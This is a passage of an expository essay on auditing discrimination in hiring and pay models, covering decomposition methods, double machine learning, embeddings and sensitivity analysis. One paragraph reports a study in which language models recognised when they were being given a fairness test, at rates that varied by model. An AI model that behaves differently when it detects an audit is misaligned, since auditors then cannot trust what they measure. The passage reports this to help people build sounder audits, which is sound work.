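In *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems*, Zhang and Kuhn (2025) tested the direct part on China's four largest job boards. In 2020 and 2021 they created 2,240 jobseeker profiles in pairs that were identical except for gender and a name to match it. Both members of a pair had the same kind of job and were looking for another of that kind in the same city.

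Jobs recommended to women paid 0.2 percent less and called for 0.9 percent less experience than those recommended to men. These gaps were small mainly because 87.6 percent of the advertisements went to both members of a pair. Among the rest, the women's jobs paid 1.54 percent less. Women's advertisements also called more often for patience, carefulness or an attractive appearance, while men's more often mentioned leadership and work under pressure.

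These differences existed before any profile had applied for a job or any recruiter could have seen it, so the boards must have been using the declared gender, which Chinese law permits. The gap in stereotypically female wording grew as the profiles applied for the jobs at the top of their lists. Past behaviour can also affect the lists through training, if a board learns from old applications and callbacks which jobs suit which profiles.

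Zhang and Kuhn gave both members of a pair the same current wage, experience and occupation, which are the things earlier discrimination is most likely to have changed. A woman whose last employer underpaid her would enter a lower current wage, and if the board matches people to jobs by their wage, it would show her worse-paid jobs than an equally able man. Because the experiment was designed to isolate the effect of gender, its near-zero result is almost no evidence about inherited disadvantage, and the 0.2 percent gap should not be read as the boards' full effect on women's pay.

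In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for a man and one for a woman in each of six racial or ethnic groups. Every version listed the same jobs, education and skills. Five language models, including GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek and the now-retired GPT-3.5, estimated a salary for each version, first as an ordinary recruiter and then as a senior expert. In both roles, every model gave the men's versions higher average estimates, by 0.98 to 2.82 percent.

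This measure mixes direct discrimination with the effect of wording, because the men's versions also used words like "decisive" and the women's used words like "empathetic". To separate the two, Keita and colleagues tested four models on 300 of the résumés, combining each kind of name and pronouns with each kind of wording. In the recruiter role, a man's name and pronouns alone raised the estimate by 1.2 to 1.5 percent in three models but had no significant effect in the fourth, GPT-4o-mini. Masculine wording raised the estimate in every model and both roles, by 1.0 to 2.9 percent.

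The effect of the name and pronouns is direct discrimination. The effect of the wording is systemic discrimination if women's applications contain it because of how other people described them, as in the recommendation letters. Keita and colleagues chose the wording themselves, so their test shows that these models respond to it but doesn't measure how much women lose in practice. Swapping only the names would have raised no concern about GPT-4o-mini, even though the model would have passed on bias from anyone who wrote about men and women differently.

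A direct effect may not be inherited from hiring records either. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested fourteen language models on 24,024 paired job postings each and found that the direction of racial bias reversed between 2023 and 2024 models, probably because developers changed how they adjust models after their main training. The bias in old hiring decisions didn't reverse in a year, so the sign of a name-swap result is poor evidence about the history behind it.

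Models can also recognise when they are being tested. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) used a follow-up question to ask models what kind of task they had been given. Sonnet 5, Terra and Gemini all identified an undisguised comparison as a fairness test every time. When applicants were presented singly, Sonnet 5 did so 10 percent of the time, Terra 44 percent and Gemini 96 percent. An auditor should therefore present applicants one at a time, in the format the firm uses, though this would have made little difference for Gemini.

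A chain of decisions can look fair overall when some of its steps do not. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examined Barcelona's public employment agency, where women were 51.5 percent of registered jobseekers and 49.8 percent of the people hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But for mid-salary jobs, the ratio between the groups' shortlisting rates was 0.786, just below the four-fifths guideline, and salary gaps persisted within 15 of 20 sectors. These are raw comparisons, not paired tests, but they show that an audit's result can depend on which decisions it includes.

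### The objection that the qualification decides everything

An auditor can make systemic discrimination larger or smaller by changing what counts as equally qualified. Suppose that, among all applicants in the earlier example, members of A average seven years of experience and members of B average four. The same model then gives these results:

| Equally qualified means | Total | Direct | Systemic |
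|---|---|---|---|
| Same file, with six years of experience | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Same work-sample result | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| All applicants count as equal | 17 | 3.5 | 13.5 |

The firm will prefer the first row, and a claimant will prefer the last. In the last row, any difference in ability also counts as discrimination, whatever its cause. Preferences, such as a wish for flexible hours, raise the same difficulty because an auditor using the framework can either count their effects as discrimination or leave them out.

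Bohren and colleagues accept that the choice matters, but reply that everyone who studies discrimination makes one, usually without saying so. A researcher who controls for everything in the file, for example, has decided that people with the same file are equally qualified. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, a 2022 survey, describes total discrimination as different treatment of people with "the same underlying types". Researchers who use this definition still have to decide what the type is and at what age it was fixed.

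I think the reply is right, but it only makes the disagreement visible and can't settle it. The 9 points are a finding about the model only if the work-sample test fairly measures who can do the job. If members of B did worse on it because they had less training, 9 is too low for an auditor who wants to count that harm, and if experience has real benefits that the test misses, 9 is too high. The auditor should report the result for each defensible qualification, with the evidence for it, and keep the name-swap result separate, because changing the name on a given file has the same effect whichever qualification they choose.

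## Estimating the split: reference group, functional form and overlap

After choosing a gap and a list of controls, an auditor still has to calculate the split, and the same records can produce opposite results depending on the method. The auditor has to estimate what members of one group would have received under a different rule, which requires choosing whose rule to apply, what functional form it can take, and how to treat people who have no counterpart in the other group.

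These choices matter most for past decisions and for models that receive group membership, because a group-blind model applies one rule to everybody.

### Whose rule to apply

The pay example used group A as the reference group. With group B as the reference group instead, the formula is:

Y_A − Y_B = b_B (X_A − X_B) + [(a_A − a_B) + (b_A − b_B) X_A]

Changing the reference group changes the slope that multiplies the difference in characteristics. It also moves the comparison of the two rules in the bracket from B's average characteristics to A's. Economists call this the *index number problem*.

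Suppose recruiters rated applicants out of 100, and the auditor controls for a test marked out of 10. The ratings follow the line 22 + 5 × mark in group A and 32 + 3 × mark in group B. The average mark is 8 in A and 4 in B, so the average ratings are 62 and 44, a gap of 18.

| Reference | Rating points per mark | Explained part | Unexplained part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 5 | 20 | −2 |
| Group B | 3 | 12 | 6 |
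| Midpoint of the two slopes | 4 | 16 | 2 |
| One line through everyone | 4.25 | 17 | 1 |

(The last row assumes groups of equal size, with a standard deviation of 2 marks in each.)

An auditor who used A's rule would report that recruiters slightly favoured group B, while one who used B's rule would report that they favoured group A by 6 points. Both calculations are right. The two lines cross at a mark of 5, with recruiters giving higher ratings to members of B below that mark and to members of A above it. The average mark is below 5 in group B and above 5 in group A. With one control, switching from one group's rule to the other's changes the sign of the unexplained part whenever the lines cross between the two groups' averages.

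Several economists have proposed different compromise rules. Cordelia Reimers used the midpoint of the two slopes, and Jeremiah Cotton weighted each slope by the group's share of the sample. Ronald Oaxaca and Michael Ransom described a general weighted average, with the weight left to the analyst. David Neumark instead fitted one regression to everybody, without a variable for group membership, as in the last row of the table.

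Each choice assumes something about how employers would behave without discrimination. Flachaire and Picard explain that using the advantaged group's rule treats the whole problem as discrimination against the disadvantaged group, whereas using the disadvantaged group's rule treats it as favouritism towards the advantaged group. Neumark's model allows for both, so the fair wage in each type of job depends on the mix of men and women who do it. With many controls, this divides the labour market into tiny markets and assumes that workers can't move between them. Cotton's weights suit the opposite extreme, in which workers move freely and employers share out the existing wage bill. Recruiters' ratings don't divide up a wage bill, so these arguments for a compromise between the two groups' rules are weaker in an audit of a screening model. Group A's rule is at least easy to interpret there, because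 it shows what ratings members of B would have received if recruiters had treated them like members of A.

Neumark's rule understates the unexplained part because its regression leaves out group membership, so the controls partly stand in for it, as experience did in the pay example. Flachaire and Picard show that if the pay difference between similar people is the same at every level of the controls, the rule multiplies that difference by 1 − R². This R² measures how well the controls predict group membership, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). In the ratings example, R² is 0.5 for a straight-line regression, so Neumark's rule gives 1 point instead of the 2 points that a regression including group membership would give.

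Flachaire and Picard give the example of adding hair length, which predicts gender but has nothing to do with pay, to a study of the gender pay gap. Under Neumark's rule, adding it pushes the unexplained part of the gap towards zero. A résumé contains many details like that. Flachaire and Picard therefore recommend reporting this R² whenever an analyst uses Neumark's rule.

The shrinkage is less predictable when the gap varies between people. In one of their examples, the unexplained part is 0.2 with either group as the reference and 0.344 with Neumark's rule. A common correction is to add group membership to the pooled regression, but this can make the estimate worse. In another example, the corrected estimate is 0.806, while using each group as the reference gives 0.214 and 0.134.

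### How often the conclusion reverses

Quintero and colleagues looked for sign reversals in intensive-care records. The gap was the difference between men's and women's death rates in hospital. They made 139 subsets of the data, such as one age band or a random half of the patients, and decomposed the gap in each with both reference groups. The controls were age, type of unit, heart rate, blood pressure, temperature and urine output. They counted a reversal if either the explained or the unexplained part changed sign.

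| Model | Subsets with a reversal | Significant at 5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 27 | 2 |
| Logistic regression | 29 | 2 |
| Neural network | 62 | 17 |
| XGBoost, which combines decision trees | 62 | 10 |
| TabPFN, a transformer pretrained for tables | 76 | 19 |

The right-hand column includes conflicts even when only one of the two estimates differed significantly from zero. A hundred of the subsets are random samples of the same 3,429 patients, so the results are far from independent.

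In one subset of 816 patients with moderately raised heart rates, the men's death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher than the women's. With linear regression, the explained part of this gap is 2.1 points when women are the reference group and −0.7 points when men are. A doctor who saw only the first estimate would conclude that the men arrived in worse condition, the opposite of what they would conclude from the second alone. Of the two estimates and the total gap, only the 2.1-point estimate is significantly different from zero.

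Their coefficients show that age accounts for about half of the disagreement. The men were almost four years older on average. In the women's regression, each year of age adds about 0.4 points to the risk of death, so age contributes about 1.5 points to the explained part. In the men's regression, it contributes almost nothing. The conflict remains with a more flexible model. For the same patients, a neural network's estimate of the explained part is 0.001 with women as the reference group and 0.053 with men.

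Pay data have the same problem. Quintero and colleagues made 217 comparisons of log income by race, sex or country of birth within American states and industries. Linear regression gave 35 reversals, 11 of them significant at the 5 percent level, and a model built from decision trees gave 29, so flexible models do not always produce more reversals than simple ones.

They recommend always reporting both versions. They object to averaging them, because a small average can come from two small numbers or from two large numbers with opposite signs.

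### When the rule is not a straight line

Fitting straight lines to a curved rule can create an unexplained part, as the example of squared experience showed, and the choice of reference group can determine its sign. Suppose a group-blind model scores everyone by x squared, where x is a recorded characteristic. Half of group A have an x of 2 and half have 3, so they score 4 and 9. Half of group B have an x of 0 and half have 1, so they score 0 and 1. The average scores are 6.5 for A and 0.5 for B, a gap of 6. The straight line through A's scores is 5x − 6, and the line through B's is x.

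| Rule used | Explained part | Unexplained part |
|---|---|---|
| A's line | 10 | −4 |
| B's line | 2 | 4 |
| The model's actual rule | 6 | 0 |

The model scores everyone by the same rule, but using A's line makes it appear to favour B, and using B's line makes it appear to favour A. Checking how well the lines fit would not reveal the mistake, because each passes exactly through every score in its own group. Averaging the two answers happens to give the correct result here, but it would leave an unexplained part of −3 if the model scored people by x cubed.

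An auditor who can run the model can score group B's files directly, changing the group field to A if there is one, instead of assuming a functional form. They need a regression for past decisions, which can't be rerun this way, or if they have excluded one of the model's inputs as an illegitimate control. A flexible regression is safer if there is enough data.

*Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups* (Koh, 2026) fits a predictive model of any kind to each group and applies both models to both groups' members. The four average predictions are enough to calculate the explained and unexplained parts. In simulations, machine-learning models recovered the true parts more accurately than linear regression when the rule was curved or the controls interacted. Linear regression was still competitive when the rule was a straight line.

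A flexible model has no slopes, so the auditor needs another way to tell which controls matter. Some tools for explaining machine-learning models use *functional decompositions*, which split a prediction into a sum of pieces, one for each input and each combination of inputs. Quintero, Stephenson and colleagues (2025) show in *Common Functional Decompositions Can Misattribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* that two popular versions can indicate different treatment where there is none.

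In an example like theirs, a model gives everyone one point per test mark and one point per year of experience. Both groups average 10 marks, but group A averages 10 years of experience and group B averages 6. Functional ANOVA, one of the two methods, centres each piece on the group's own average, so the piece for experience is "years minus 10" in group A and "years minus 6" in group B. For a person with 6 years, those pieces are −4 and 0, so A's rule appears to give 4 points less for the same experience. The constant terms, 20 and 16, differ by 4 in the other direction, so the total unexplained part is still zero. Only the breakdown is wrong, but an auditor who reads the line for experience will wrongly conclude that the model rewards experience differently in the two groups.

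For additive rules like this one, with independent inputs, they prove that functional ANOVA avoids the error only if the groups have the same average on every term, in which case there is no gap to explain. The other method, accumulated local effects, fails when the score is one input multiplied by another. A decomposition that does not depend on how the inputs are distributed avoids the error, but it may rely on the model's predictions for combinations of inputs that no real applicant has.

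### People without a counterpart

No regression can fix the problem in the x-squared example, because every member of A in the records has an x of at least 2 and every member of B has an x of at most 1. The groups have no *common support*, meaning no range of characteristics that includes members of both, so any estimate of A's rule for someone with an x of 0 is a guess.

Strittmatter and Wunsch (2021), in *The Gender Pay Gap Revisited with Big Data*, measured the lack of overlap in pay records for 1.7 million employees in Switzerland. When they looked for men who matched each woman on every recorded characteristic, with age and tenure grouped into bands, 89 percent of women in the private sector and 70 percent in the public sector had no match. Fogel and Modenesi (2024), in *Detailed Gender Wage Gap Decompositions*, point out that matches become scarcer with each added control. An auditor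 who adds controls to reduce omitted-variable bias therefore makes the overlap worse.

An ordinary Oaxaca-Blinder regression *extrapolates* A's line to people unlike anyone in A, so the result depends on an assumed shape that analysts can't check against the data. *Trimming* instead drops people without a counterpart. Flachaire and Picard show that this amounts to assuming no unexplained gap for the people dropped, unless the analyst explicitly restricts the question to those who remain.

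Trimming can remove the people an audit is about. Suppose a firm has 100 employees in each group. In group A, 80 have ordinary jobs with average pay of $20 an hour, and 20 are executives who earn $50. All of group B have ordinary jobs and average $18. The total gap is $8, but an auditor who controls for job level and trims the executives finds a gap of only $2. If the firm never promotes members of B to executive posts, trimming has removed the evidence of that exclusion.

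The economist Hugo Ñopo proposed a way to keep it, which Fogel and Modenesi also use:

total gap = explained part + unexplained part + s_A (O_A − I_A) − s_B (O_B − I_B)

The explained and unexplained parts here cover only people inside the overlap. For each group, s is the share of members outside the overlap, O is their average pay, and I is the average pay of members inside it. In the example, the executives contribute 0.2 × ($50 − $20) = $6, and the last term is zero. We can't tell from the formula whether the $6 is fair, but using it keeps the amount in the report.

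In the Swiss data, limiting the comparison to women with comparable men and using a more flexible wage equation reduced the standard estimate of the unexplained gap by up to 39 percent. Strittmatter and Wunsch recommend matching women and men exactly on a few important characteristics, then matching them on the probability of being a woman, as predicted from their other characteristics. This method gave an unexplained gap 23 percent smaller than the standard estimate in the private sector and 50 percent smaller in the public sector. The smaller estimates cover only women who had comparable men, and those women may not be typical.

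Comparing more similar workers does not always explain more of the wage gap. Fogel and Modenesi studied formal jobs in the Rio de Janeiro area, where men earned 16.7 percent more than women on average. They inferred workers' skills from their job histories and corrected for men and women with similar skills being sorted into different jobs. Nearly all of the gap remained when they compared men and women with similar skills who did similar work.

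### Double machine learning in steps

Machine-learning models can fit curves and interactions that an auditor would not think to specify. But developers design them to predict well, and a model that predicts pay well can still estimate a pay gap poorly. Lasso regression, for instance, drops controls that add little to its predictions. If the regression also includes group membership, lasso tends to drop controls closely related to membership, which brings back omitted-variable bias.

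*Double machine learning* reduces such errors by combining a model of the outcome with a model of group membership. Flachaire and Picard adapt it to decompositions. With A as the reference group, it estimates the unexplained part as follows:

1. Divide the records at random into, say, five parts and set one aside.
2. Use the other four to train two models. One predicts the outcomes of A's members from the controls. The other predicts e, the chance that a person with given controls belongs to A.
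3. For each member of B in the part set aside, predict the outcome under A's rule and subtract the actual outcome.
4. For each member of A in that part, subtract the predicted outcome from the actual one and multiply the difference by (1 − e)/e, the odds that someone with those controls belongs to B.
5. Add up all the results from steps 3 and 4, and divide by the number of B's members in that part.
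6. Repeat with each part set aside in turn, and average the five answers.

Step 4 corrects errors in the outcome model. Suppose the model's predictions are $1 too low for people whose files look like those of B's members. Step 3 then understates the gap by $1. Step 4 gives the most weight to members of A with similar files, for whom the predictions are also $1 too low, and so adds the missing $1 back.

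The estimator is *doubly robust*, meaning that with enough data it is right if either model is right. If both are slightly wrong, the remaining error is roughly the product of their errors, so it is usually small. The models are trained on separate records because a model that had memorised the pay of A's members would show no errors for step 4 to correct. Together, these features let the auditor calculate a valid confidence interval even though both models are imperfect, but they do not correct for factors missing from the file.

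An auditor who uses Neumark's rule has to change the steps. Flachaire and Picard prove that the usual protection against small errors then requires an outcome model trained on both groups together. For either group's own rule, or a fixed average of the two, that protection requires a separate model for each group. In their simulations, pairing a rule with the wrong type of model made confidence intervals less reliable as the sample grew, because the intervals narrowed around a slightly wrong value.

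Double machine learning doesn't solve the problem of missing counterparts either. If e is 0.01 for some member of A, that person counts 99 times in step 4, and an unusual salary could determine the result. Neumark's rule avoids these extreme weights because it follows the outcomes of whichever group nearly everyone belongs to. This also tends to shrink the unexplained part.

### Splitting each part by variable

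A firm that learns it has an unexplained gap will want to know where the gap comes from. In a linear regression, the explained part splits naturally into one term for each control, but the unexplained part does not. For categories such as departments, the split of the unexplained part depends on an arbitrary choice.

A regression can't give every department its own coefficient as well as an intercept. The analyst omits one department, and the coefficients for the others measure pay relative to it. Suppose a firm has two departments, and half of group B works in each:

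| | Sales | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Group A's hourly pay | $20 | $16 |
| Group B's hourly pay | $17 | $15 |
| Gap | $3 | $1 |

With A as the reference group, the unexplained part is $2, the average of the two gaps. If the analyst omits the dummy variable for support, the intercepts differ by $1. The premium for working in sales is $4 in A and $2 in B, and half of B works in sales, so "department" contributes the other $1. If the analyst omits the dummy for sales instead, the intercepts differ by $3 and "department" contributes −$1. The firm could therefore use the same pay data to claim that departments widen or narrow the unexplained gap.

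*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) warns of this sensitivity in its own decomposition. In the explained part, the choice of omitted department affects the terms for single departments but not their total. For the unexplained part, it is better to report the gap within each department, here $3 and $1, because those figures don't depend on that choice.

With a curved rule, even the explained part has no natural breakdown by feature, because each feature's contribution depends on the order in which the features are changed. Suppose a score is test mark times years of experience. Members of A have a mark of 3 and 3 years of experience, and members of B have a mark of 1 and 1 year, so the scores are 9 and 1. Raising B's test mark to 3 adds 2 points, and then raising experience to 3 years adds 6. In the opposite order, experience adds 2 and the test mark adds 6. Koh averages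 each feature's contribution over every possible order, which credits each with 4 points. This is a version of the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it.

The calculation uses hybrid people, with some characteristics from A and the rest from B, so it also needs a way to pair members of the two groups. Koh pairs them to minimize the total difference between partners' characteristics. The pairing never affects the totals, but it can affect each control's share unless the rule is additive. For linear regression, the result is the ordinary breakdown at the midpoint of the two slopes, so it can hide a change of sign when the reference group is switched.

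### What to report

The report should begin with the total gap and its standard error, since a gap that could easily be due to chance is hardly worth explaining. It should then give both parts of the split, with their standard errors, using each group in turn as the reference. The auditor can estimate the standard errors with a *bootstrap*, which draws many random samples with replacement from each group's records and repeats the calculation on each one.

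If the two versions have different signs, the report should show the gap at several levels of the most important control. In the ratings example, recruiters rated members of A 4 points lower than members of B at a mark of 3, but 8 points higher at a mark of 9. A firm can act on these separate gaps more easily than on an average gap of 2 points.

The auditor should compare a linear estimate with a flexible one. If the two disagree, the auditor should look for nonlinear effects or interactions. The auditor also needs to report what share of each group has no counterpart in the other, which jobs or backgrounds those people have, and how much of the gap lies outside the overlap. The report should include the trimming rule and the largest weight given to any one person.

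All these decisions belong in the written plan that justifies the controls. Strittmatter and Wunsch used one survey to produce 90 estimates of the unexplained gap for each sector, varying only the overlap requirement, the estimator and the form of the wage equation.

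## Testing how far unrecorded factors could change the answer

All 90 of those estimates used the same list of recorded characteristics, so changing the estimator can't show what the unexplained part would have been if the survey had asked one more question. In an audit of hiring, the missing item might be an interview that nobody wrote down. The auditor can't measure its effect, but can work out how strong that effect would have to be to change the conclusion.

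### Omitted-variable bias in the linear case

Suppose recruiters rated past applicants by this rule:

rating = a + b × experience + c × interview + d (for members of A)

Here d is the bonus that recruiters gave people simply for belonging to A. The file contains no interview marks, but the marks may be related to what it does contain. The best straight-line description of that relation is:

interview = p + q × experience + δ (for members of A)

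The number δ is the difference in average interview marks between members of A and members of B with the same experience. Substituting the second line into the first gives the only regression that the auditor can run:

rating = (a + cp) + (b + cq) × experience + (d + cδ) (for members of A)

The auditor wants to estimate d but gets d + cδ, where c is the effect of the missing factor on the rating and δ is the groups' difference in that factor at equal experience. The omitted-variable bias is cδ, so there is no bias if either c or δ is zero.

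Let each year of experience add 4 points to the rating, each interview mark add 3, and membership of A add 5. Members of A average two more years of experience, and each year goes with half a mark more in the interview. The result then depends on δ:

| A's lead in interview marks at equal experience (δ) | Total gap | Explained by experience | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 11 | 8 |
| 0 | 16 | 11 | 5 |
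| −1 | 13 | 11 | 2 |
| −2 | 10 | 11 | −1 |

If the interview marks were recorded, the unexplained part would be 5 in every row. Leaving them out can enlarge it, shrink it or reverse its sign. In the row where δ is 0, members of A still average one mark higher in the interview, but only because they have more experience. Adjusting for experience therefore also accounts for the difference in interview marks, and the unexplained part is correctly estimated as 5.

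### Knowing the model but not the recruiters

An auditor with full access to a model can list every input it uses, so a decomposition of the model's scores omits a factor only if the auditor deliberately excludes it as an illegitimate control. If the vendor hides some inputs, the auditor can't be sure how the model treats the two groups. This doubt applied to the direct effect of race on the COMPAS score.

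Full access to the model doesn't reveal what the recruiters knew. Not knowing this doesn't affect claims about the model's rule, but it weakens the claim that the past decisions were unfair, and therefore the claim that the model inherited an inequity.

When δ is 1, the groups are of equal size, and experience has a standard deviation of two years within each, a group-blind model that learns to predict ratings from experience alone will give 6.3 points per year. The auditor can see that rule exactly. Within each group, a year of experience goes with only 5.5 points, so the other 0.8 comes from the difference between the groups. It adds 1.6 points to the gap in scores. The recruiters' bonus for A contributed 1.0 of those points and A's better interviews contributed 0.6, but the auditor might call all 1.6 inherited bias. If δ were −1, the auditor would find only 0.4, although the bonus would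 still contribute 1.0.

Some audits can avoid this problem. Byun, Sam and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, study past decisions by people who saw risk factors missing from the records. They estimate patients' risk without bias by using data from before a new treatment existed, when it could not have affected anyone's outcome. From this they calculate limits on how often high-risk patients in each group got the treatment. In records of Paxlovid, a Covid-19 drug, they found a racial inequity that unrecorded factors could not explain, even if those factors were as strong as important recorded ones. A firm would need similar data, such as records from a period when it hired every applicant, and few firms have them.

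### What a compressed work history leaves out

Sometimes the facts missing from a regression are on record, but in a form too large to include. The number of possible careers, for example, grows exponentially with the years worked, so an analyst has to replace each career with a shorter summary. A *representation*, or *embedding*, is a list of numbers that a model computes to summarise a career, a text or another complex record. Vafa and colleagues, whose wage study appeared in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in June 2025, worked out how such a summary can bias the unexplained gap.

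The CAREER model turns a sequence of jobs into 64 numbers. It was first trained on 24 million résumés, then adjusted, or *fine-tuned*, on 91,391 observations from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics. Those records place each job in one of 330 occupations and show when people were unemployed, studying or keeping house.

Their formula for the bias, with men as the reference group, amounts to this:

bias = (men ÷ women) × average over men of [(pay given summary − pay given history) × (odds given history − odds given summary)]

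"Pay" is the average pay of men with that summary or history, and "odds" is the ratio of women to men who have it.

Suppose a firm has 100 male and 100 female managers. Eighty of the men used to be engineers and earn $40 an hour, and twenty used to be bookkeepers and earn $30. Twenty of the women are former engineers and eighty are former bookkeepers, and they earn the same as men with the same past job. If a summary records only the job title "manager", average pay is $38 for men and $32 for women, and the $6 gap is unexplained. The full job history explains the whole gap. The formula also gives $6 for the unexplained gap. For former engineers, the two differences are −2 and −0.75, which multiply to 1.5. For former bookkeepers, they are 8 and 3, which multiply to 24. The average over the men is 80 percent of 1.5 plus 20 percent of 24, which is 6.

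A summary can therefore drop a great deal without harm, provided that what it drops about pay is unrelated to what it drops about gender. Fine-tuning a model only to predict pay doesn't guarantee this. A detail that barely improves the pay predictions may be closely tied to gender, and the model can discard it at little cost in accuracy. Vafa and colleagues propose three kinds of *debiased fine-tuning*:

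- Multi-task fine-tuning trains one representation to predict both pay and gender, and minimises the combined error.
- Projection fine-tuning alternates between the two goals, training on pay until the predictions stop improving and then on gender.
- Difference-based fine-tuning starts with separate predictions of pay and gender from work history. It then trains a new representation to predict how the pay difference between men and women varies from one history to another.

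Nobody knows the true unexplained gap in real data, so the researchers tested the methods on 270 partly artificial data sets. The careers were real, but a much larger network generated the pay and group labels, with a gap the researchers chose. All three methods came closer to the true gap than ordinary fine-tuning did. The advantage was largest when the same aspects of a career determined both pay and group. When no aspect determined both, multi-task fine-tuning made little difference.

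For the real survey, the results were compared with those from a standard regression that included schooling, years of experience, industry and 21 broad occupations. The last column of the table below gives each unexplained gap as a share of the raw gap in log wages.

| Adjusted for | Women's pay as a share of men's | Share of the gap left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.5% | 100% |
| Standard variables | 88.6% | 47% |
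| Full history, projection | 90.4% | 40% |
| Full history, multi-task | 90.7% | 38% |
| Full history, difference-based | 93.4% | 27% |

Every version with the full history explains more of the wage gap than the standard model. The size of the increase is less certain because the three versions differ by up to 3 percentage points. The standard errors, about 0.1 points, don't reflect these differences because they are calculated with each trained model held fixed. Vafa and colleagues prefer the difference-based estimate because it did best on a check that had tracked accuracy in the artificial data.

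The added detail also reduced the overlap between men and women. Dropping people whose history predicted their gender with at least 99 percent probability removed about 16 percent of the observations. A stricter limit of 95 percent removed about 41 percent, but the estimates hardly changed.

Much of what the standard variables missed concerned managers. Managers who had been computer scientists or engineering technicians were mostly men and earned more than other managers. Another group of managers, 79 percent of them women, had been secretaries or bookkeepers. The first group may have different skills, or they may do a different job, since the occupational codes have no entry for "engineering manager".

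### Embeddings as controls

Auditors of hiring models face the same problem with résumés, which they can turn into embeddings and use as controls. The embedding that best predicts recruiters' decisions may still give a biased split of the gap. In the wage study, CAREER fine-tuned only for pay explained 51.5 percent of the variation in wages among people it had not seen, compared with 46.8 percent for the multi-task version and 50.3 percent for the projection version. But in the artificial data, the multi-task and projection methods gave better estimates of the gap.

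An off-the-shelf embedding was not trained on pay or gender. *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (Freyaldenhoven, 2026) studies what such embeddings preserve by modeling each document as a mixture of topics. In this model, controlling for the embedding is equivalent to controlling for the mixture of topics, so it removes the bias only if the mixture captures everything relevant. For example, an embedding might show that a résumé is mostly about marketing and a little about finance. If recruiters cared whether the applicant had led a team, and the topics don't reflect that, team leadership remains an omitted variable.

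An embedding can also contain too much information. *The Confounder Trap* (2026) examines text representations that encode the treatment under study, which reduces overlap. In an audit, the treatment is group membership, which a résumé reveals through names and pronouns. An embedding that captures these can identify the group so reliably that few people have a counterpart in the other group. The paper proposes masking the words that define the treatment before the model reads the text. The model still learns to predict the treatment from the remaining words, because relevant factors usually predict it too.

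An auditor should mask the group markers, fine-tune the embedding on both the decisions and group membership, and check the overlap. Repeating the decomposition with more than one embedding is also worthwhile. If the unexplained part changes a lot between embeddings, at least one of them has left out something important.

### Sensitivity analysis as a procedure

When the missing facts are nowhere on file, the auditor can still calculate how much they could matter. Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett developed a widely used method for linear regression in 2020. Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, extended it to flexible models that analysts estimate with double machine learning. For a regression with a single coefficient for group membership, the limit on the bias is:

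|bias| ≤ S × √(R_Y × R_G ÷ (1 − R_G))

R_Y is the share of the remaining variation in the outcome that the missing factor explains, after accounting for the controls and group membership. R_G is the share of the remaining variation in group membership that it explains, after accounting for the controls. The scale S is computed from the data as the standard deviation of the outcome that remains after accounting for the controls and group membership, divided by the standard deviation of group membership that remains after accounting for the controls.

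The procedure has five steps:

1. Estimate the unexplained part with the recorded controls.
2. Calculate S.
3. Find the *robustness value*, the strength at which a missing factor could bring the unexplained part to zero if R_Y and R_G were equal.
4. Measure an important recorded control in the same terms, as a benchmark.
5. Argue from knowledge of the job how strong a missing factor could be, and report the resulting range.

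In the recruiters' example, with δ equal to 1, the unexplained part is 8 points. Suppose ratings vary with a standard deviation of 10 points among people with the same experience and group. S is then about 22.4, and the robustness value is about 30 percent. If the auditor thinks interviews explain at most 36 percent of the remaining variation in ratings and 5 percent of that in group membership, the bias is at most about 3 points, and the true figure lies between about 5 and 11. Even if interviews explained all the remaining variation in ratings, the bias would be at most about 5 points.

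The limit is a worst case because it assumes that the factor's two relations line up perfectly. *Sensitivity Analysis for Causal ML* (2025), a case study from the travel company Booking.com, points out that a missing factor causes bias only if it helps explain both sides and the errors it causes on each side are systematically related.

Chernozhukov and colleagues illustrate step 5, the hardest, with 401(k) plans, which are retirement accounts offered by American employers. Eligible workers had about $9,000 more in net financial assets than similar ineligible workers. The robustness value, which here also allowed for sampling error, was 5.4 percent. Firms that offer a plan may differ from others in unrecorded ways, such as how much they add to workers' contributions. The researchers built a worst case from the maximum employer contribution, 5 percent of income, over three years. From this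 they assumed that differences between firms explain about 4 percent of the remaining variation in assets. By similar reasoning, they assumed that these differences explain 3 percent of the remaining variation in eligibility. Both numbers are below 5.4, so the estimated effect stays positive, with a lower confidence limit of $2,497.

Other methods, including the sensitivity step of risk-adjusted regression, can assume a limit on how far a missing factor changes each person's odds. Chernozhukov and colleagues object that a limit for every person is stricter than necessary, because the bias depends only on averages.

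### A third as strong as occupation

Fukai, Kawata and colleagues (2025), in *Gender gap in the desired wages*, applied this kind of analysis to 2.9 million people who registered for full-time work at Japan's public employment offices in 2019. The registration form asks for the lowest monthly pay the person would accept. Women's answers averaged 17.6 percentage points lower than men's. The decomposition gave these parts:

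| Factor | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Age | −1.2 |
| Desired region | 0.5 |
| Desired occupation | 3.5 |
| Unexplained | 14.8 |

They then used occupation as the benchmark. Missing factors such as skills, experience or more detailed job preferences could account for the whole unexplained part if they were about a third as strong as occupation.

This is possible even though occupation accounts for only 3.5 points, because the benchmark concerns how much of the variation in desired pay and in gender a factor explains. A factor can explain a lot of both while contributing little to the gap. The worst-case limit assumes that the missing factors all push in the same direction, whereas occupation's effects evidently do not. The paper's introduction obscures this distinction by describing the unexplained part itself as about a third of occupation's contribution, when it is more than four times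 that contribution.

Fukai and colleagues consider a third of occupation's strength substantial because occupation is such a powerful predictor. I find the result less reassuring because the data include neither education nor work experience, which together could plausibly be a third as strong as occupation. The researchers also compressed the occupation control to save computing time, replacing each occupation with numbers such as the pay that employers offered for it. Two occupations with similar pay but very different shares of women would look much the same, so some of the 14.8 points may still be due to occupation.

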